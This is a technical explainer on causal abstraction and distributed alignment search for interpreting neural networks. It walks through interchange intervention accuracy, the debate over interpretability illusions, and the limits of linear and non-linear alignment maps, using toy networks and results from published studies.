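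The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening and then translating always gives the same result as translating and then intervening. In symbols,

$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}(\tau(x)),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, $x$ is an input, $I \leftarrow i$ is an intervention that sets part $I$ of the network to the value $i$, and $\tau$ is the translation. The equation has to hold for every input and for every intervention that has a counterpart in the algorithm.

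On the left-hand side, copying the sum from the state (−1, −1) into the state (4, 2) sends the agent west, as before. On the right-hand side, the algorithm's target is east on the base input and west on the source input. Replacing east with west makes the algorithm output west too, so the two sides agree.

If the researcher had instead assigned the target to the first neuron, the algorithm would still predict west. But copying that neuron leaves the agent heading east. This one disagreement is enough to reject the alignment map, but not the algorithm, because a different map may work.

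In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment map simplifies the network by ignoring some parts, merging others into single variables, and merging many values into one. In the toy network, with its axes turned by 45 degrees, the map ignores the difference between the neurons' values and merges all positive sums into "east".

When researchers test an alignment map with interchange interventions, each internal value gets its meaning from the inputs that produce it. If the algorithm's target is west for some grid, then the value the network computes at the chosen location when given that grid means "west". A value that no input produces has no meaning, so the algorithm makes no prediction about it. If grids with different targets produced the same value, the map would give that value two meanings, and the algorithm could not be an abstraction of the network under that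 map.

For a small enough network, one can check every case. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that takes two pairs of shapes, each shape a triangle, square or pentagon, and outputs true if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. With 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs, copying one intermediate variable from a source input to a base input gives 81² = 6,561 combinations. Copying both variables, each from its own source, gives 81³ = 531,441. The network and the algorithm agreed on all of these combinations.

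### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, and they have far too many inputs to check them all. Researchers therefore sample interchange interventions and report the share on which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{network's output after swap } n = \text{algorithm's output after swap } n\big].$$

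This is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). When the source and the base are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is ordinary accuracy.

An edit that does nothing can have an IIA of 80%. Suppose the algorithm predicts a new output for only 20% of the pairs. If the network solves the task, its unchanged output is correct for the other 80%. Those pairs are still useful for detecting edits that damage the network. But to learn whether an edit redirects the network, researchers should also separately check the pairs on which the output should change, or compare the score with that of a random subspace.

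### Learning the subspace

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for an alignment map with a high IIA. It uses the same kind of edit as any other interchange intervention, but gradient descent chooses the subspace. Take an agent that receives an instruction to fetch either a key or a coin from a grid containing both. The steps are:

1. **State the algorithm and its variable.** Here the variable is the target, key or coin, and the algorithm takes a step towards the target.
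2. **Build triples of a base input, a source input and an expected output.** On the base grid, the instruction names the key, which is above the agent, and the coin is to the left. The source instruction names the coin. If the target changes to the coin, the agent should move left on the base grid.
3. **Choose a site and a subspace size $k$.** The site might be the last token at layer 12, with $k$ = 4.
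4. **Learn an orthogonal matrix $R$.** The matrix turns the axes of the activation state. The search swaps the first $k$ rotated coordinates from source to base, turns the axes back, and lets the network finish. It then adjusts $R$ to make the expected output more likely, leaving the network's own weights fixed.
5. **Score the result on new pairs.** The IIA on pairs that the search did not train on shows whether the subspace works in general.

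The choice of source matters in step 2. If the coin is below the agent on the source grid, the source run's next move is down. Swapping in a subspace that encodes the next move would then send the agent down, while swapping in one that encodes the target would send it left. Well-chosen triples can therefore distinguish a goal from a plan, which probes and single swaps often fail to do.

In symbols, the edited state is

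$$h' = R^{-1}\big(M R\,h_{\text{source}} + (1 - M)\,R\,h_{\text{base}}\big),$$

where $M$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero. This is the interchange intervention from the first section with $P = R^{-1}MR$. Editing single neurons is the special case in which $R$ leaves the axes where they are, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out. An orthogonal matrix can rotate or reflect the axes but can't stretch them, so everything outside the chosen subspace keeps its base value.

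Rotation replaces a choice among separate neurons with a continuous search. Suppose the toy network has base state (4, 2) and source state (−1, −1), $k$ is 1, and the search starts at the first neuron's axis. The table shows what happens as the direction turns towards the second neuron's axis.

| Angle | Edited state | Sum | Difference | Agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (−1, 2) | 1 | −3 | east |
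| 10° | (−1.36, 1.05) | −0.31 | −2.42 | west |
| 38° | (−0.56, −1.56) | −2.12 | 1.00 | west |
| 45° | (0, −2) | −2.00 | 2.00 | west |
| 90° | (4, −1) | 3 | 5 | east |

At 0° the edit fails, but a slight rotation lowers the sum, so gradient descent can adjust the angle in the right direction. A researcher who only recorded whether the agent changed course would see no difference between 0° and 5°.

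The table also shows why the search needs many pairs. On this pair, an edit along any direction between about 8° and 68° sends the agent west, and the sum is lowest at 38° rather than at the correct 45°. The 38° edit also changes the difference, which encodes the wall distance, from 2 to 1. Training would penalize that change only if the wall distance affected the correct output on some of the pairs.

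### The first experiments

In their 2023 paper on DAS, Geiger and colleagues tested three algorithms as descriptions of how the trained network judges whether two pairs of objects are alike. The first algorithm works out whether each pair matches and compares the two results. The second has a variable only for whether the first pair matches. The third stores only the identity of the first object and does the rest of the computation in the last step. All three solve the task perfectly, so we can't distinguish between them by looking only at the network's behaviour.

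They compared DAS with two methods that stay on the neuron axes. One searched blocks of adjacent neurons by brute force, and the other rounded the rotation that DAS had learned to the closest assignment of neurons. The table shows the best IIA in the network's first layer; chance is 0.50.

| Variables in the algorithm | DAS | Blocks of neurons | Closest neuron match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
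| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The second algorithm scores almost as highly as the first because a network with both variables also has the first variable. A high IIA therefore doesn't show that an algorithm is the only correct description of the network.

DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 using the whole 16-neuron layer, with eight rotated dimensions assigned to each variable. The IIA was 0.97 with two dimensions per variable and 0.88 with one, so a few directions carried most of the information.

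The brute-force search tried only 32 blocks, out of about 600 million ways to choose 16 of the 32 neurons. It scored lower than the rounded rotation (0.60 against 0.73), so it missed better sets of neurons. Geiger and colleagues estimated that trying every set would take 6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 19 years, while DAS took 502 seconds.

The site mattered as much as the rotation. In the same 16-neuron network, the best IIA for the two-variable algorithm fell from 1.00 in the first layer to 0.57 in the second and 0.50 in the third. Perhaps the network had already combined the two results by then. (*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) found that the drop disappears when the search can use non-linear maps.)

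### Two words that looked like one variable

The second experiment used BERT, an older language model, which Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned to predict whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differ in one word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car" instead of "taxi". If the sentences contain "not", the one with "car" entails the one with "taxi" instead.

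The natural algorithm has one variable for whether there is a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. At layer 9, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 with 256 dimensions for each variable, while the closest neuron match reached 0.51. The paper's nine scores for the brute-force search are identical, to two decimals, to those in the equality experiment. At least one set is probably a copying mistake, so the neuron match is the safer comparison in both experiments.

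The 1.00 is also less reliable here than in the equality network. The paper reports the best of three runs, scored on the training pairs, and DAS had much less data for BERT relative to the size of the matrix it fit. It used 24,000 pairs to fit a matrix with 589,824 entries, compared with 640,000 pairs for a matrix with at most 1,024 entries in the equality task.

The researchers then checked whether the entailment variable was a single variable. They kept the first rotation fixed and learned a second one within the subspace it had found, looking for a half that encoded the identity of one word. The IIA was 0.97 to 0.98. The subspace mostly stored the identities of the two words, from which later layers could work out the entailment value. The same test on the equality network gave about 0.51, so that network seems to store whether the first pair matches without keeping the objects' identities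 in the same subspace.

For example, suppose the base words are "mammal" and "animal" and the source words are "poodle" and "dog". In both pairs the first word entails the second, so copying a stored verdict would change nothing. But copying only the source's second word produces "mammal" and "dog", and being a mammal doesn't entail being a dog. If half of the subspace encodes the second word, copying that half should flip the network's answer.

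"Word identity" may be slightly too specific. The researchers always chose replacement words that were more general or more specific than the word they would be compared with, so a subspace that held only a score for how general each word is might have passed the same test. In either case, the subspace holds two separate pieces of information and not just the result of comparing the words.

A supposed goal variable could break down in the same way. Suppose an agent always goes for the nearer of a key and a coin. A researcher proposes the variable "target", runs DAS, and finds a subspace where interventions redirect the agent every time. The subspace might encode the agent's choice, or only the distances to the two objects, which later layers compare.

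Suppose the key is 2 steps away and the coin 5 on the base grid. The researcher has two source grids on which the agent goes for the coin. On one, the key is 6 steps away and the coin 3. On the other, the key is 4 steps away and the coin 3. Copying the whole subspace from either source sends the agent to the coin. If the subspace holds distances, copying only the key's distance gives different results:

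| Source grid | Key's distance after the edit | Coin's distance | Agent goes for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key 6, coin 3 | 6 | 5 | coin |
| Key 4, coin 3 | 4 | 5 | key |

If the subspace stored the agent's choice, that choice would be "coin" on both source grids, so copying all or part of it should have the same effect both times. If a second rotation finds a half of the subspace that behaves as in the table, the subspace carries part of the agent's map, and the agent chooses the target later. The first IIA of 100% would still be a correct score, but a researcher who called the subspace "the goal" would wrongly expect the agent to keep going for the coin after someone moves it further away.

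### Learning the size of the subspace

In the original method, the researcher has to choose $k$ by hand. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes the usual solution, which is to train DAS separately for several values of $k$ and keep the best. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, trying every value is impractical, and a badly chosen one may miss the variable.

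Boundless DAS, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Interpretability at Scale*, learns the size together with the rotation. It replaces the all-or-nothing swap with a weight for each rotated coordinate. For a variable that occupies the coordinates between the boundaries $b_1$ and $b_2$, coordinate $k$ has the weight

$$m_k = \sigma\!\left(\frac{k - b_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2 - k}{\beta}\right),$$

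where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The edited coordinate is $m_k$ times the source value plus $1 - m_k$ times the base value. Suppose $b_1$ is 0 and $b_2$ is 100. When $\beta$ is 10, coordinate 70 has a weight of about 0.95 and coordinate 130 a weight of about 0.05, so gradient descent can see the effect of moving the boundary. As training goes on, $\beta$ shrinks and the boundary sharpens. For the final test, the researchers round every weight to 0 or 1.

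Wu and colleagues applied distributed alignment search to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model that follows instructions. They told it to say yes only if a price lay between two given amounts, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. They tested four algorithms as possible descriptions of how the model does this. The first has a variable for whether the price is above the lower limit, and the second adds one for whether it is below the upper limit. Their best interchange intervention accuracies (IIAs) were 0.90 and 0.86, respectively. The third algorithm computes the midpoint of the range, and the fourth stores the range as a single item. Their best IIAs were only 0.70 and 0.72, compared with about 0.60 for a random rotation.

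The two limit checks seem to appear around layer 10, just after the price, and then move to the last token before the answer. At the first site, the IIA for the two-check algorithm was 0.83 with the learned rotation and 0.53 with a random one. Each variable took up 5% to 10% of the dimensions when the search succeeded, but in failed searches the boundary shrank until the subspace had no dimensions.

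The best evidence that the checks are real is that the learned alignments transferred well to new settings. When the researchers took a rotation learned for the range from $5.49 to $8.49 and applied it without retraining to the range from $2.51 to $5.51, the best IIA stayed at about 0.95. In the two-check experiments, it fell only from 0.86 to 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the instructions. It was also 0.83 when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". A subspace that only pushed the model towards the word "Yes" should have failed this last test.

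Boundless DAS still has to be given a site, meaning a layer and token position to search. Wu and colleagues trained it at seven layers and many token positions. According to *PLOT* (2026), DAS is accurate when given a candidate site, but finding the right site can require training it at a great many. *PLOT* instead narrows down the site in stages, using a mathematical technique for matching two sets of items. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) lists two other extensions. HyperDAS trains a second network to choose the location, and MDAS trains the search to change one attribute of an entity without changing the others.

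Averaging over pairs can also hide which inputs an algorithm applies to. An IIA of 80% could mean that every swap is somewhat unreliable, or that the algorithm describes the network perfectly on some inputs and badly on others. After DAS has found the best site, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) swaps the subspace between every pair of sampled inputs, in both directions, and looks for groups within which at least 98% of the swaps work. For an agent, such groups might show that it uses a target variable on open grids but not in corridors.

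### How DAS compares with other methods

The MIB benchmark, released in 2025, tests how well different methods find a known variable in language models. Each method selects which part of a state to copy, and the score is the IIA on new inputs. In one task, the model answers questions about a city's continent, country or language, and the edit should change one of these without changing the others. Another task is two-digit addition, where the variable is whether to carry a one. A third uses multiple-choice questions, with one variable for the position of the right answer and another for the answer itself.

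*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the benchmark's original results and those of new entries. The table gives the IIA for Llama-3.1-8B in percent, averaged over layers. A trained mask selects which neurons, principal components (the directions along which states vary most) or SAE latents to copy.

| What the method copies | Continent | Country | Language | Carry | Answer position | Answer |
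|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 53 | 47 | 47 | 35 | 46 | 77 |
| Principal components | 62 | 48 | 53 | 37 | 53 | 65 |
| SAE latents | 64 | 50 | 55 | 38 | 58 | 80 |
| Neurons | 68 | 53 | 58 | 47 | 66 | 86 |
| DAS subspace | 75 | 58 | 63 | 54 | 77 | 94 |
| DAS plus tanh | 84 | 70 | 72 | 53 | – | – |
| DAS plus a small network | 83 | 70 | 72 | – | 81 | 95 |

DAS beats every other original method in all six columns. SAE latents do worse than plain neurons in all six, even though researchers developed SAEs because neurons seemed to be the wrong units. The comparison favours DAS, because it can rotate its axes to fit the labelled pairs, while the other methods can only choose from a fixed list. But the scores come from new inputs, so the advantage is not just a better fit to the training pairs.

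The gap is smaller if one can pick the best layer for each method. In Llama, DAS, neurons and the whole state all reach 100% at their best layers when the target is the answer itself. The rotation seems to matter most when a state holds several variables at once, such as a city's country and language, since copying the whole state also copies the unwanted variables.

DAS doesn't always score highest. For the carry in the smaller Gemma-2-2B, it scored 31% on average, against 33% for neurons. At its best layer it scored 35%, against 43% for neurons and 44% for SAE latents. All of these scores are low, and the problem may be the hypothesis that the model carries a one, rather than the methods. People learn to carry when they add on paper, but Feucht and colleagues' account of addition in Llama-3.1-8B, which uses circles of different periods, has no obvious place for a carry.

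The last two rows of the table are the shared task's only entries in this category. Both come from one team and extend DAS with non-linear functions. One adds only tanh, which squashes numbers into the range from −1 to 1, and the other adds a small neural network during training. They gained 8 to 12 points with Llama on the questions about cities and at most 4 on the multiple-choice questions, while the tanh version gained nothing on addition. The small network did about as well as tanh alone, so most of the improvement seems to need little extra flexibility. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods can find features that the model doesn't have, and they ask for more checks before treating the gains as evidence of better explanations.

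### What the search cannot find

DAS tests only the algorithms that a researcher proposes. If an agent heads for whichever square it visited least recently, but the researcher proposes only "key" and "coin" as goals, every score may be low even though the agent has a definite goal. Wu and colleagues give this as one reason why a failed search does not prove that the structure is missing. Their other reason is that the search might miss a highly non-linear encoding. The onion representations in small recurrent networks are an example, since searching for a separate subspace for each position failed there.

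DAS requires the subspaces for different variables to be orthogonal. In the pentagon example, five goals share two dimensions, so DAS could not give each goal its own subspace. It could still find the plane that contains all five and copy the current goal from one run to another. DAS would therefore work if a researcher treated the goal as one variable with five values, but not if they treated it as five separate yes-or-no variables.

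A search at one site can't find a variable that the network spreads across several sites. In the grid agent, swapping the entire state at one layer never changed the move, so learning a rotation at that layer would probably not have helped.

The most important limitation for goals is that the source and base must have different values of the variable. Suppose the third number in an agent's state encodes its aim and is 5 whenever the aim is the marked square G. If the aim is always G, the base state might be (4, 2, 5) and the source state (−1, −1, 5), so copying the third number replaces 5 with 5 and changes nothing.

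More generally, let $u$ be the direction that carries the aim. If the aim is the same in every run, then

$$u \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}) = 0$$

for every pair. DAS can only add parts of $h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}$ to the base state. Including $u$ in the subspace therefore produces exactly the same edited state as leaving it out, and gradient descent has no reason to turn towards it. The expected outputs don't help either, because an algorithm with a variable for the aim and an algorithm that simply always heads for the G make the same predictions on every pair.

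For their swaps, Arghal and colleagues used pairs of grids that differed in the position of either the agent or the G. They kept only pairs on which the model chose a best move on both grids before the edit, so that poor performance could not explain a failed swap. These pairs are suitable for finding a variable for the G's position as the agent represents it, or for the move the agent plans. But they can't reveal a variable for aiming at the G rather than at something else, even if a search on them achieves high IIA.

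The obvious remedy is to vary the aim, for example by telling the agent to fetch the key in half of the runs. The aim has to vary independently of everything else. If the key is always in the west when the agent is told to fetch it, and the coin is always in the east when the agent is told to fetch that, a subspace that encodes only "west" or "east" will pass every test. Putting both objects in random places on every grid removes this correlation.

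That works only if the instructions change what the agent pursues. If training has given an agent an aim that no input changes, there is no source run to copy a different value from, and values that no input produces have no meaning under causal abstraction. Occasional lapses might provide some variation. GPT-OSS-20B picked up a useless key in some runs, so a researcher could try copying states from those runs into runs where it ignored the key. But the two groups of runs probably also differ in other ways, such as how close the key was to the agent's path, and the search could pick up one of those differences instead.

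## How a flexible search can find variables that are not there

After a null result, a researcher can always widen the search by trying more sites, learning the direction instead of choosing it by hand, or allowing a more powerful alignment map. Each step makes it less likely that the search will miss a real variable. But a wide enough search can also find edits that redirect the network's behavior through a variable it doesn't normally use.

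### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network with only three neurons. The network receives a number $x$, computes the state $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

Only the third neuron carries the input to the output. The first neuron also holds $x$, but nothing downstream depends on it, so it is disconnected. The second neuron is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on every real input but would change the output if it took another value.

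Suppose a researcher copies parts of the state from a run on the input 5 into a run on the input 1.

| What the edit copies | Edited state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between the first and second neurons | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| First and second neurons | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

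Copying the halfway direction works exactly as well as copying the third neuron. The two runs differ along this direction only because the first neuron differs by 4. But an edit along the direction has to move both neurons equally, so it adds 2 to each. The dormant neuron goes from 0 to 2 and raises the output by 4. Copying both neurons in full has no effect, since the dormant neuron is 0 in the source run too. A search that scores edits only by their outputs, as DAS does, scores the third neuron and the halfway direction equally.

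Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. To write "Mary", the model keeps track of whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work had traced this information from attention heads in layers 7 and 8 to heads in layers 9 to 11. Between these two groups of heads is a block of 3,072 neurons (an MLP layer) that seemed to contribute very little. The researchers used DAS to find one direction in this block and another in the residual stream just after it. They copied the value along each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each edit removed, where 100% means the model has no preference left on average.

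| What the edit copies | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Copying the whole MLP state slightly increased the model's preference for the right name, but copying only one learned direction within that state removed almost half of that preference. The MLP layer compresses its 3,072 numbers into 768 before passing them on, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions can't affect anything downstream. Removing the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions removed most of the effect, which shouldn't happen if the model really uses that direction. The equivalent removal in the residual stream made little difference.

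The researchers tested the directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, so overfitting doesn't explain the result. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. A random layer can't contain a variable that the model learned, so the layer's position between the heads that send the information and the heads that use it seems to be enough to produce such a direction. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect such directions to be common in MLP layers between components that communicate.

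They found similar directions for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Copying one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, although copying the whole MLP state had almost no effect. They also showed that ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing a model's weights, is nearly equivalent to this kind of edit in layers 20 to 35. This would explain why earlier researchers could use ROME in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

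#### Whether these are illusions

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that these directions are simply a feature of distributed representations, and that the test for illusions also rejects good directions.

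Their example is the toy network's third neuron, which carries the input but would be an illusion by this test. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a part that can't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), since 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Removing this part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). An edit with that vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the full effect.

The 20% depends on leaving the remaining vector at its length of 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1, as an ordinary edit along a direction requires, moves the output all the way to 5. Rescaling does the same for the halfway direction, because the output in this network depends on only one direction, and the remainder of any other direction must lie along it. Without rescaling, the halfway direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the third neuron does. So neither version of the test distinguishes the third neuron from the halfway direction here.

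Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the axes can turn the "illusory" direction into the neuron that carries the signal. They think the distinction is more meaningful in a language model, where the equivalent rotation would have to mix attention heads with MLP layers.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. Copying the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. In their own replication, a direction in the residual stream changed it in 70%. They add that a large percentage can correspond to a tiny change. For example, lowering the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would remove about half of the preference without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the 46.7% still matters because several components normally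 contribute to the same signal, and three edits of this size would change the answer. Wu and colleagues have a stronger case on the evidence about facts, because each of those directions was fitted to a single pair of facts and only had to make the model return the source run's answer.

It is also possible that the MLP layer contains two real pathways for name order that normally cancel out, and that the edit changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they think it unlikely that so many layers would contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly. The disagreement may be narrower than it looks, since both papers accept the algebra and find a direction for name order in the residual stream. Geiger also co-wrote both the reply and the published version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). For someone looking for a goal, the most important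 number is probably the −8%, because it shows that swapping the MLP layer's whole state between real inputs doesn't redirect the model, whatever the layer contains.

### Objectives that reward larger effects

In the residual stream, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole state that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can outdo the whole. Let $\Delta = h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}$, and let $w$ be the gradient, which measures how much the output rises for a small step along each axis. To a first approximation, copying along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes the output by

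$$(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta),$$

and copying the whole state changes it by $w \cdot \Delta$. If one splits the state into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to the effect of the whole. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others, taken together, move the output back.

Suppose $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, so the input changes only the first coordinate, but the output depends equally on both. Copying the whole state raises the output by 1. The best single direction lies halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$. Copying along it moves the state by (0.854, 0.354) and raises the output by 1.207. The extra 0.207 comes from the second coordinate, which the input never changes. Copying along the perpendicular direction moves that coordinate back by the same amount and lowers the output by 0.207.

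If the gradient turns to $w = (0, 1)$, the output no longer depends on the first coordinate. Copying the whole state then has no effect, but copying along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ moves the state by (0.5, 0.5) and raises the output by 0.5. This is the same dormant pathway as before, where the first coordinate is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant.

In general, if the angle between $\Delta$ and $w$ is $\theta$, the largest effect of a single direction, as a multiple of the whole-state effect, is

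$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

At an angle of 45 degrees, one direction can have 1.207 times the effect of the whole state. In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of about 80 degrees just before the output. At that angle, one direction can have more than three times the effect of the whole state.

#### Changing only the objective

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the expected answer becomes more likely. This loss favors directions with larger effects, even when those effects already exceed anything the network produces by itself. To test whether this explains the excess, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS with different objectives from the same random starting directions, using 14 language models and 90 tasks, including grammar, sentiment and facts about cities.

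At the last state before the output, swapping the whole state has the same effect as replacing the input. When distributed alignment search (DAS) was trained with cross-entropy, it found a direction that exceeded this effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where such a direction existed. The median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the whole-state effect, depending on the model. When DAS was instead trained with a squared error that penalised any departure from the whole-state effect, the median result was 3% away from it. Since nothing else had changed, most of the excess came from the objective.

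They also tested CDAS, a variant that Bao and colleagues proposed in 2026. It trains the same kind of swap to match the source run's whole next-token distribution, instead of making one answer as likely as possible. At the last state, its median effects were 0.91 to 1.06 times the whole-state effect.

Neither alternative solved the problem earlier in the network. In six small models, the researchers identified 4,630 combinations of layer and sentence part where swapping the whole state had no clear positive effect, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence. DAS with cross-entropy still had a clear effect at 4,300 of them, and CDAS at 3,720. Most of the cross-entropy effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the input. Both methods were trained to reproduce the full effect of a new input, even at places that contribute little or nothing to it. When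 Tanyel and Ayvaz instead used squared error to match the effect of swapping the whole state at each place, the learned effects stayed close to that effect.

Some of the inflated effects were large. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B reads a film review containing the words "sweet" and "cherished" and then judges the film. Copying the whole layer 10 state at "cherished" from a negative review produced about 10% of the effect of changing the whole review, while copying only its component along the DAS direction produced 86%. The DAS effect fell to 9% when the model's later attention patterns were held fixed, so the edit had worked mainly by changing how strongly later tokens attended to other parts of the text, including the edited word.

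IIA can be inflated too. In the six models, intervening with DAS had a significantly larger effect than replacing the whole state at 16,489 places, and was also significantly more accurate at 8,800 of them. A high IIA for an agent's "goal" subspace could therefore partly reflect how strongly the search was optimized to produce the expected move.

But an excess doesn't show that a direction is wrong. Makelov and colleagues found an excess for their direction in the residual stream, which passed their other tests. The whole state is also a fair reference only when the edit should make the network behave as it did on the source input. The MIB benchmark's questions about cities don't meet that condition, because an edit there should change only one fact.

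### Alignment maps without limits

So far, the searches have all used linear maps, in which a rotation separates the variable from the rest of the state. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and some variables, such as the onion representations in small recurrent networks, have no subspace of their own. It would be natural to let the alignment map be any reversible function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that this makes the result meaningless. Under five assumptions, some map makes any algorithm for a task an abstraction of any network that solves it, at least for interventions with values that real inputs produce:

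1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different states at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one state that leads to it.
4. One can divide up the network's neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. Suppose an agent fetches a key or a coin by using a memorised move for every combination of instruction and grid, with no variable for its target. Each input leaves a distinct state, so a map can identify the input from the state and assign it two labels, "target" and "everything else". A swap then combines the target from one input with everything else from another. The map can translate this combination into any state from which the agent makes the expected move,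 and the third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. Every swap succeeds, so the agent appears to have a target variable, although the map introduced it.

The researchers also trained such maps, using small reversible networks. They tested an untrained network with random weights on the task of judging whether two pairs of objects are alike. Their most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%, where chance is 50%. On sentences like those about Mary and John, they reached an IIA of about 100% with untrained Pythia language models of every size they tried. They could also fit the algorithm to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task, though less well than to the untrained versions.

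Random networks are an important control for linear searches too. Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on random networks in their 2023 paper, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* notes that it sometimes scored above chance. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a similar finding from CausalGym, a benchmark of grammar tasks, where DAS found effects in newly initialised models. Linear maps have this problem to a lesser degree than more complex ones. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the most complex map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The linear map's score rose roughly as the model's performance did.

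#### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't cover linear maps because they can't treat each state separately. In the two-neuron network, a rotation has one adjustable number, the angle. Once the researcher chooses the angle, the formula for an interchange intervention determines the edited state for every pair of inputs. If the agent moves the wrong way on one pair, the researcher can't correct that pair without changing the others. A linear search can therefore fail, as DAS did when Geiger and colleagues looked for the identity of the first object in the equality network. But in large models, a rotation has so many adjustable numbers that it can still overfit.

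The theorem also does not guarantee that anyone can learn the map from a limited set of examples, or that the map would work on new inputs. The proof assumes complete knowledge of the network and its states. In practice, even the non-linear maps stayed near 50% for the identity of the first object, although further experiments suggested that the network does encode it. The maps were probably too small. When the researchers trained a map for the name task on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA was low. A map that found a general variable for name order should have worked with any names.

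Still, the learned maps generalised to new inputs of the kind they had been trained on, including in untrained networks, so an ordinary train-test split would not have revealed the problem.

The dilemma in the paper's title is how to choose the map. A linear map may miss real variables, but if non-linear maps are allowed, there is no principled way to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Research on probes faced the same question and never settled it. The researchers lean towards linear maps in the Pythia experiment because the linear scores followed the model's ability, but they admit that they can't justify this preference formally. Even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so the map may have learned part of the task itself. The same doubt applies to the gains from the non-linear versions of DAS in the 2025 shared task.

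### Edited states that the network never produces

An interchange intervention sets the edited part to a value it takes on some real input, but the combination with the rest of the state can still be new, as with the compass heading edited one coordinate at a time. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that copying single coordinates will eventually produce such states unless the real ones fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. The researchers also found that steering with average differences, reconstructing states with sparse autoencoders, and Boundless DAS all moved states away from those language models normally produce.

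A new combination of values can be harmless. If later layers depend only on whether a number is positive, copying in a larger positive number may not change what those layers compute. Whether the new combination matters also depends on whether the researcher wants to control the network or explain it.

The paper gives an example of a harmful case. A small circuit receives four numbers, $a$ to $d$, and has three units:

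$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d - 0.5),$$

$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - c - d).$$

It answers "A" if their sum is positive and "B" if it is zero. Each answer has two natural states. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), so a researcher adds this vector to the B states to turn them into A states.

| State | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Answer |
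|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
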